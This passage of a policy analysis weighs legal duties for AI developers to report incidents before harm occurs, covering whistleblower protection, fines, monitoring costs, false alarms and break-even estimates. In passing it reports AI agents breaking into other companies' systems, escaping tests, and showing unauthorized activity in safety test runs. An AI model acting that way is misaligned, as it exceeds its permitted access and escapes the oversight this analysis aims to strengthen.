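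Whistleblower protection here depends on what triggers the duty to report. If an AI agent breaks into another company and hurts nobody, its developer usually doesn't have to report the incident to California, so an employee who reveals the developer's silence isn't revealing a breach of that duty. If the duty applied before harm occurred, the same silence would be unlawful, and the existing whistleblower rules would protect the employee.

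SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that involve no violation, but much more narrowly:

- The employee must be a "covered employee", whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI says it is unclear whether this includes most people who work on safety and security or only a small team.
- The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", with its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI worries that such a high and uncertain bar will discourage people from speaking. New York's general whistleblower law covers a danger to even one person.
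- Contractors and outside evaluators generally have no protection, although outsiders ran or hosted the tests in half of the six incidents compared earlier.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it, and the burden of proof shifts to the employer. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which LawAI calls meagre. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and tell the board about disclosures every quarter, which would make it hard for the board to claim it didn't know.

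It is less clear what the state can do with an employee's report. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

The EU's arrangements cover more people. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes an AI Office inbox that takes anonymous reports from anyone professionally connected to a model provider, including contractors. Businesses that build products on another company's model can also complain, though not anonymously, that the provider has broken its incident-reporting duties. Wiblin sees some signs that large majorities in the new US Congress might support federal whistleblower protection for AI staff.

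### Evidence from outsiders

Companies can't fully control what outsiders discover. The CNA article *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI firms often disclosed this year's breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

An authority can also use outside discoveries to estimate how many incidents it is missing. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, and outsiders independently find 10, of which developers had reported 8. If developers reported the same 80 percent of all incidents, the total would be about 50. The authority knows of 42, including the two that only outsiders found, so it would be missing about 8. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Here it would probably give too low a total, because outsiders rarely see near misses that stay inside a company, and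 companies have more reason to report an incident that someone else may already know about.

Government testers are another source, since they can discover how a model behaves without relying on its developer. Their budgets vary widely. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper commentary, puts the annual budget of the main US testing center at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. The American center's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the administration recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Even a well-funded, independent tester sees only its own tests, so it wouldn't learn of a near miss during a company's training run.

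### Whether fines could deter concealment

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A company that cares only about money will conceal an incident if reporting it costs more than the fine multiplied by the chance of being found out. The table shows how likely discovery would have to be before the largest possible fine made concealment more expensive, on average, than reporting. It uses an invented figure of 10 million for what a report would cost the company in lost sales and delays, and treats dollars and euros as equal.

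| Law and company | Largest fine | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU, turnover of 500 million or less | 15 million | 67% |
| EU, turnover of 5 billion | 150 million | 7% |
| EU, turnover of 20 billion | 600 million | 1.7% |

California's fine is smaller than the cost of reporting, so on its own it wouldn't deter this company even if exposure were certain. Repeated incidents don't change this, because each one the company concealed could add a fine but would also spare it an embarrassing report. The European maximum could deter a large company, though the Commission may well impose less. If it fined the largest company in the table a tenth of the maximum, the chance of exposure would have to be at least 17 percent to deter it.

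A company exposed for hiding something may also lose customers and investors. If their departure meant losing 200 million in business, the company would do better to report whenever the chance of exposure was above 5 percent, even with no fine. Adding California's fine of 1 million would lower that threshold by less than 0.03 percentage points. A safe harbor that halved the cost of reporting would lower it to 2.5 percent. With fines at California's present level, a legislature would gain much more by making exposure more likely and reporting less expensive than by relying on the fine.

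Regulators also have tools other than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects the EU to issue more corrective orders than major fines in its first year of enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system until the company can prove compliance could hurt more than a single fine.

### What the White House's demand has produced

Voluntary reporting avoids some of these problems. A company can describe a strange event without deciding whether it fits a legal definition, and the government can start collecting reports before lawmakers agree on one. But the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Before this year's incidents, the Future of Life Institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. All of them except xAI had joined an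 agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but it was unclear how they used the agreement.

In October 2026 the White House's new task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents, which was something between a request and a duty. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's leaders warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Anthropic had already reported its model's visa applications to the State Department before the demand, so its report isn't evidence that the demand works.

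No federal law supported the demand. Delo notes that the task force is not a regulator, and that the accord AI companies signed with Trump in September neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets a deadline. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the accord as a voluntary commitment to internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, called incident reporting a central priority, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* says the group was considering mandatory requirements. One of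 its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, had already said that the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

Progress since then has been modest. On 12 November Michael described work on national standards for reporting safety incidents. On 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Some of those controls should keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways, so the auditors might come across unreported incidents. The newspaper's summary of the White House's account of the meeting mentions no duty to report such incidents to the government. The task force's 120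 days began when it adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*, so it has until about 12 February 2027.

A company that ignores a voluntary request to report hasn't broken any rule. If reporting is a legal duty, an employee can report a violation, an authority has grounds to ask for records, and a court has a basis for a penalty. The duty can therefore change how companies behave even if officials rarely catch one that fails to report. A voluntary channel is still useful alongside it for unusual events that don't fit the law's definition of what must be reported.

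### When harm hides its cause

Harm-based duties are easier to enforce only if people can connect the harm to an AI system. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, witnesses can see what happened and whose robot it was. But if someone makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, the doctors treating the victims can't see the conversation. The developer may hold the only record of it, and can stay silent about the deaths almost as easily as about a near miss. Victims of a cyberattack may likewise never learn that the attacker used stolen model weights. SB 53's harm-based triggers also take effect only when the developer discovers the incident, so they too give developers an incentive not to look for incidents.

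The objection therefore succeeds against a pre-harm duty on its own, because officials would depend on each company's honesty and attention. It is much weaker against a duty that comes with compulsory monitoring, preserved logs and protected whistleblowers, which create evidence and witnesses where a near miss would otherwise leave none. Some incidents would still go unreported, such as one that no monitor caught, or one that only a few loyal executives knew about and that affected nobody outside the company. Officials also can't treat a low number of reports as evidence that a company's models are safe until they know how hard the company looks for incidents.

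## What early reporting costs and when it is worth it

Monitoring, preserved logs and outside investigations make it easier to enforce a duty to report before harm occurs, but they cost money. Early reports can also distract officials with false alarms, leak security details, expose companies to lawsuits and discourage them from running tests that might reveal problems. Officials have estimated dollar amounts only for staff time and record-keeping. The evidence for the other drawbacks is mostly argument and comparison with other industries.

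### Staff time and records

California expects to spend little on SB 53, about $2.7 million a year across two agencies, and only part of their work under the law concerns incidents. The governor's budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, and eight positions and $2.1 million a year for the Department of Justice after a slightly more expensive first year, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Legislators had passed the bill without an estimate for the office. Shortly before the final vote, the department said it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, according to the California Senate's floor analysis, but that estimate included reviewing incident reports, a job that late amendments gave to the office. California would bear most of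 the budgeted cost under its harm-based triggers anyway, so a pre-harm trigger would add only the cost of handling more reports.

No official estimate covers what AI companies would spend. The nearest comparison is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 federal law that will require companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report substantial cyber incidents. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, estimated in April 2024 that its proposed rule would cover 316,244 organizations and produce 210,525 reports over eight years. It expected industry to spend $1.4 billion:

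| Cost to industry | Estimate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule and keeping up with it | $1,056 million | 73% |
| Preserving data and records | $306 million | 21% |
| Writing reports | $79 million | 5% |
| Help-desk calls and enforcement | $4 million | Under 1% |

Writing the reports is a small part of the total cost. CISA assumed a first report would take three hours, which comes to about $260 at its average hourly rate. Almost 13 million companies outside the rule would spend $432 million finding out that it doesn't apply to them, over five times the cost of writing all the reports. An AI law that covers only a few developers would avoid nearly all of the cost of finding out who is exempt.

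Other costs could be higher for AI. CISA assumed that an incident produces four terabytes of data, while Anthropic's later, larger search for intrusions covered 481 million transcripts and raised the number found from three to four. Three hours is also probably too short for a report on hundreds of agents acting together. But a responsible company would investigate such an event anyway, so only the extra work counts as a cost of the duty.

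The federal government would spend another $1.2 billion, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity*. That brings the total to $2.6 billion, or about $12,000 per report. The figure is rough because CISA's high estimate of the number of reports is more than five times its low estimate.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, argues that reporting may be cheaper than other ways to measure and reduce AI risk. A company pays only when an event occurs, and the authority can wait for reports instead of constantly inspecting. This is less true of a duty that includes compulsory monitoring, which costs money even when nothing happens.

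### False alarms

A broad trigger can use up officials' attention even if each report takes little effort. Commenters on CISA's rule warned that its definition would flood the agency with reports of low-impact incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues say that overly inclusive criteria have sometimes caused problems in other fields, because they risk "drowning signal in noise". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that companies also have to check many alerts from their own automated monitors, and that this work may increase as AI systems grow.

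None of these sources gives a false-alarm rate for early AI reports, but an invented example shows how much the number of reports matters. Suppose California's two new employees have 3,400 working hours a year between them, and 10 serious reports take 200 hours each, leaving 1,400 hours for everything else. If 190 minor reports also arrive, the employees can spend more than seven hours on each. If 1,990 arrive, they can spend only 42 minutes on each, and they have to find the 10 serious reports among 2,000.

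Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening the criteria after reviewing the first reports. Their reason is that narrow criteria make reports consistent and complete. A short list of observable events could do that too, so their reasoning is compatible with a duty to report before harm occurs, even though their recommendation, taken literally, is not. A list also makes reports easier to sort, as the NRC found when it used one to rule out most of the reactor reports it screens.

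### Leaks, lawsuits and avoided tests

A leaked report can do more damage if the company filed it before any harm occurred, because the weakness it describes may still be there. A developer that explains within 72 hours how its agent escaped may not have fixed the flaw yet. An authority that collects such explanations from every leading developer would also attract spies. Commenters on CISA's rule objected to collecting sensitive information from companies that were themselves victims. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk if the government has good information security. It is unclear whether a small state office could meet that condition, and nobody has estimated the chance of a leak.

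A candid early report can also help a plaintiff sue the company later. Damages cost society much less than they cost the company, because the money goes to the victim. Society loses when the fear of lawsuits leads companies to write vaguer reports or stop looking for problems. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of fines can deter the people whose reports would be most informative. They suggest that the two goals may need separate systems. A safe harbor would be a cheaper compromise than running two systems.

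The least studied drawback of early reporting is its effect on testing. At least four of the six incidents compared earlier began in tests, so a duty that covers testing would fall most heavily on whoever runs the hardest tests. A company might respond by running easier tests or stopping a test before anything reportable happens, and either response would leave everyone knowing less about the model.

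Paperwork alone probably wouldn't discourage companies from testing. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorized activity in 10 of 122 test runs. If each of those 10 had required a report costing $50,000, the average cost would have been about $4,100 per run. If the law had allowed a single combined report, the average would have been about $410. Companies may be much more afraid of bad publicity, a risk that keeping reports confidential would reduce.

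Exempting all tests would remove the deterrent but also exclude most of the incidents that prompted calls for earlier reporting. A narrower exemption could cover only behavior that stays inside the test environment, although companies might dispute where that environment ends. Bommasani and colleagues instead suggest exempting developers from compulsory reporting if they do enough verifiable testing before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing, but officials might not hear about failures the tests had missed.

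### Sunstein's objection to precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle, which call for regulation whenever an activity might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is uncertain. He mainly objected that such a principle gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks too. Keeping a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated, so a regulator who has to prevent every possible harm can neither approve the drug nor delay it. Similarly, giving up nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Sunstein argued that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks, especially vivid ones, and overlook others.

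A duty to report anything that might lead to harm would require a report of every flaw, even though a report could leak a dangerous method or distract officials from a worse incident.

In the same book, Sunstein still accepted special measures against catastrophe, an idea he developed in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argued that if a harm is irreversible and better information may arrive later, it makes sense to pay something now to keep options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. For catastrophic harms, he thought regulators could sometimes justify more protection than the expected loss alone would suggest. He still wanted them to account for a precaution's costs and the new risks it creates.

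Supporters of early reporting can reply that a reporting duty provides information without forbidding anything. Bommasani and colleagues similarly describe reporting as a starting point for regulation that doesn't necessarily add further requirements. This answers the complaint about paralysis, because a legislature can require reports about a danger without deciding whether to restrict the technology. Early reporting also fits Sunstein's argument about irreversible harm, since it provides information while there may still be time to use it.

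The reply doesn't show that the information is worth its price. A report helps prevent harm only if it leads someone, such as an official or another developer, to act differently. Otherwise the money spent on it is wasted, however alarming the report. And if officials respond by restricting a model, the restriction has drawbacks that the reporting duty alone did not. A legislator therefore has to ask how much harm the reports are likely to prevent.

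### A break-even calculation

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an authority receives 200 reports a year and each costs $50,000, made up of 240 hours of a company's time at $150 an hour and $14,000 of the authority's time. The total is $10 million a year. These assumptions are fairly cautious, since Manifold's ledger of publicly reported incidents averages about 47 a year and $50,000 is about four times the cost per report in the estimates for CISA's rule.

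The duty pays for itself if the fall in the yearly chance of a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, is at least $10 million:

| Size of the loss | Fall in yearly chance needed |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.01 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.001 percentage points |

Whether reporting can lower the yearly chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, depends on how likely the disaster was to begin with and how often a report would prevent it. Suppose the yearly chance of a $100 billion AI disaster is 1 percent. Suppose also that half of such disasters would have a visible warning, companies would notice and report half of those warnings, and one report in ten would lead someone to prevent the disaster. Reporting would then prevent one disaster in 40 and lower the yearly chance by 0.025 percentage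 points. That is worth $25 million a year, two and a half times the cost. Nobody knows whether an initial chance of 1 percent or 0.1 percent is closer to the truth, and at 0.1 percent the benefit would be $2.5 million a year, less than the duty would cost.

The case is much weaker for a $1 billion loss, the property-damage threshold in California's SB 53. If reporting prevents one such loss in 40, the yearly chance of the loss would have to be 40 percent for the duty to break even. Preventing losses just above that threshold is therefore a poor justification on its own. The case for the duty has to include deaths, much larger losses or frequent smaller ones.

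### When the assumed loss decides the answer

Someone who wants the calculation to favor reporting can always assume a larger loss. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, a duty that costs $10 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million. A duty that costs $10 billion a year would need to lower it by only 1 in 10,000. No study could detect a change of 1 in 10 million, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumed loss.

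The same reasoning can be used against reporting. If leaked reports raised the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 10 million, that increase would cancel the benefit. When the possible loss is large enough, a guess about a tiny probability can determine whether reporting seems essential or reckless, which is Sunstein's objection in numerical form.

The claim that early reporting makes a catastrophe less likely needs evidence separate from any argument about how bad the catastrophe would be. An authority could record how often a report led someone to repair a flaw, warn a target or find the same failure elsewhere. It could also send its staff mock reports to see whether they recognize the serious ones and how long they take to respond. The best example so far of a disclosure having such an effect is Anthropic's first search, which found three intrusions after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face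 attack. But that search followed a public announcement, not a report to an authority, and nobody has shown that it prevented a disaster.

A legislator could also ask whether the duty would be worthwhile even if it did not reduce catastrophic risk. If 200 reports a year prevented two ordinary break-ins that would have cost $5 million each, the duty would break even. An authority could check this claim within a few years, because ordinary break-ins are common enough to count and victims know roughly what the break-ins cost them. Any reduction in catastrophic risk would then be an additional benefit.

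### Cheaper designs and what they give up

*Covering few developers* saves the most, judging by the estimates for CISA's rule. Supporters of SB 53 told legislators that it would place no burden on smaller companies, since it applies only to those training models with enormous amounts of computing. But a narrow law can miss important developers. Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on company size, such as the number of employees, because small companies like China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. A computing threshold avoids this problem, but outsiders may be unable to check how much computing a company used. Bommasani and colleagues also warn, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it applies to them. A law limited to developers also leaves out the laboratories that test their models.

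A short first notice lets a company report before it understands what happened. Under CISA's proposal, companies could answer some required questions with "unknown at this time." They would have 72 hours to report from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. CISA expects that a company's technical experts, rather than its executives, will usually form that belief within hours. Companies would keep adding important information until they told CISA that the incident was over and resolved.

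This approach postpones much of the work but doesn't remove it. CISA expects a first report to take three hours and a supplementary report 7.5, and supplements account for 30 percent of the expected reports but 52 percent of the cost of writing them. Early notices will also include more false alarms. Letting technical staff decide whether to report saves executives' time, but executives may then not learn of a warning they should have acted on. The approach has a legal advantage in the United States. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts there are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosure if it is factual and uncontroversial than if it is highly subjective. A first notice can state what an agent did and leave the company's opinion about catastrophic risk for later.

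*Confidential handling* reduces embarrassment and the danger of leaks, but other developers learn less. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The law covers so few developers that a detailed description could identify the company, but a vague one might not help anyone find the same flaw. A year is also a long wait, given that Anthropic announced its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies could share anonymized findings with other developers who would benefit. An agency could do this within days and give the technical details only to the companies that need to make repairs.

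*Accepting one report for several authorities* would help a developer that has to notify California, New York, Illinois and the EU about the same event. CISA's rule exempts companies that have reported to another federal agency if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The second authority then depends on the first to pass the report on quickly and in full. This also works only if the first authority requires reports of every event the second one covers. If another state required reports of near misses, a report to California could not replace them, because developers usually wouldn't have to report near misses to California.

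A broad duty can also take longer to introduce. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but more than four years later companies still did not have to file reports under it. CISA's rule drew objections to its scope, cost and overlap with other reporting requirements. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).
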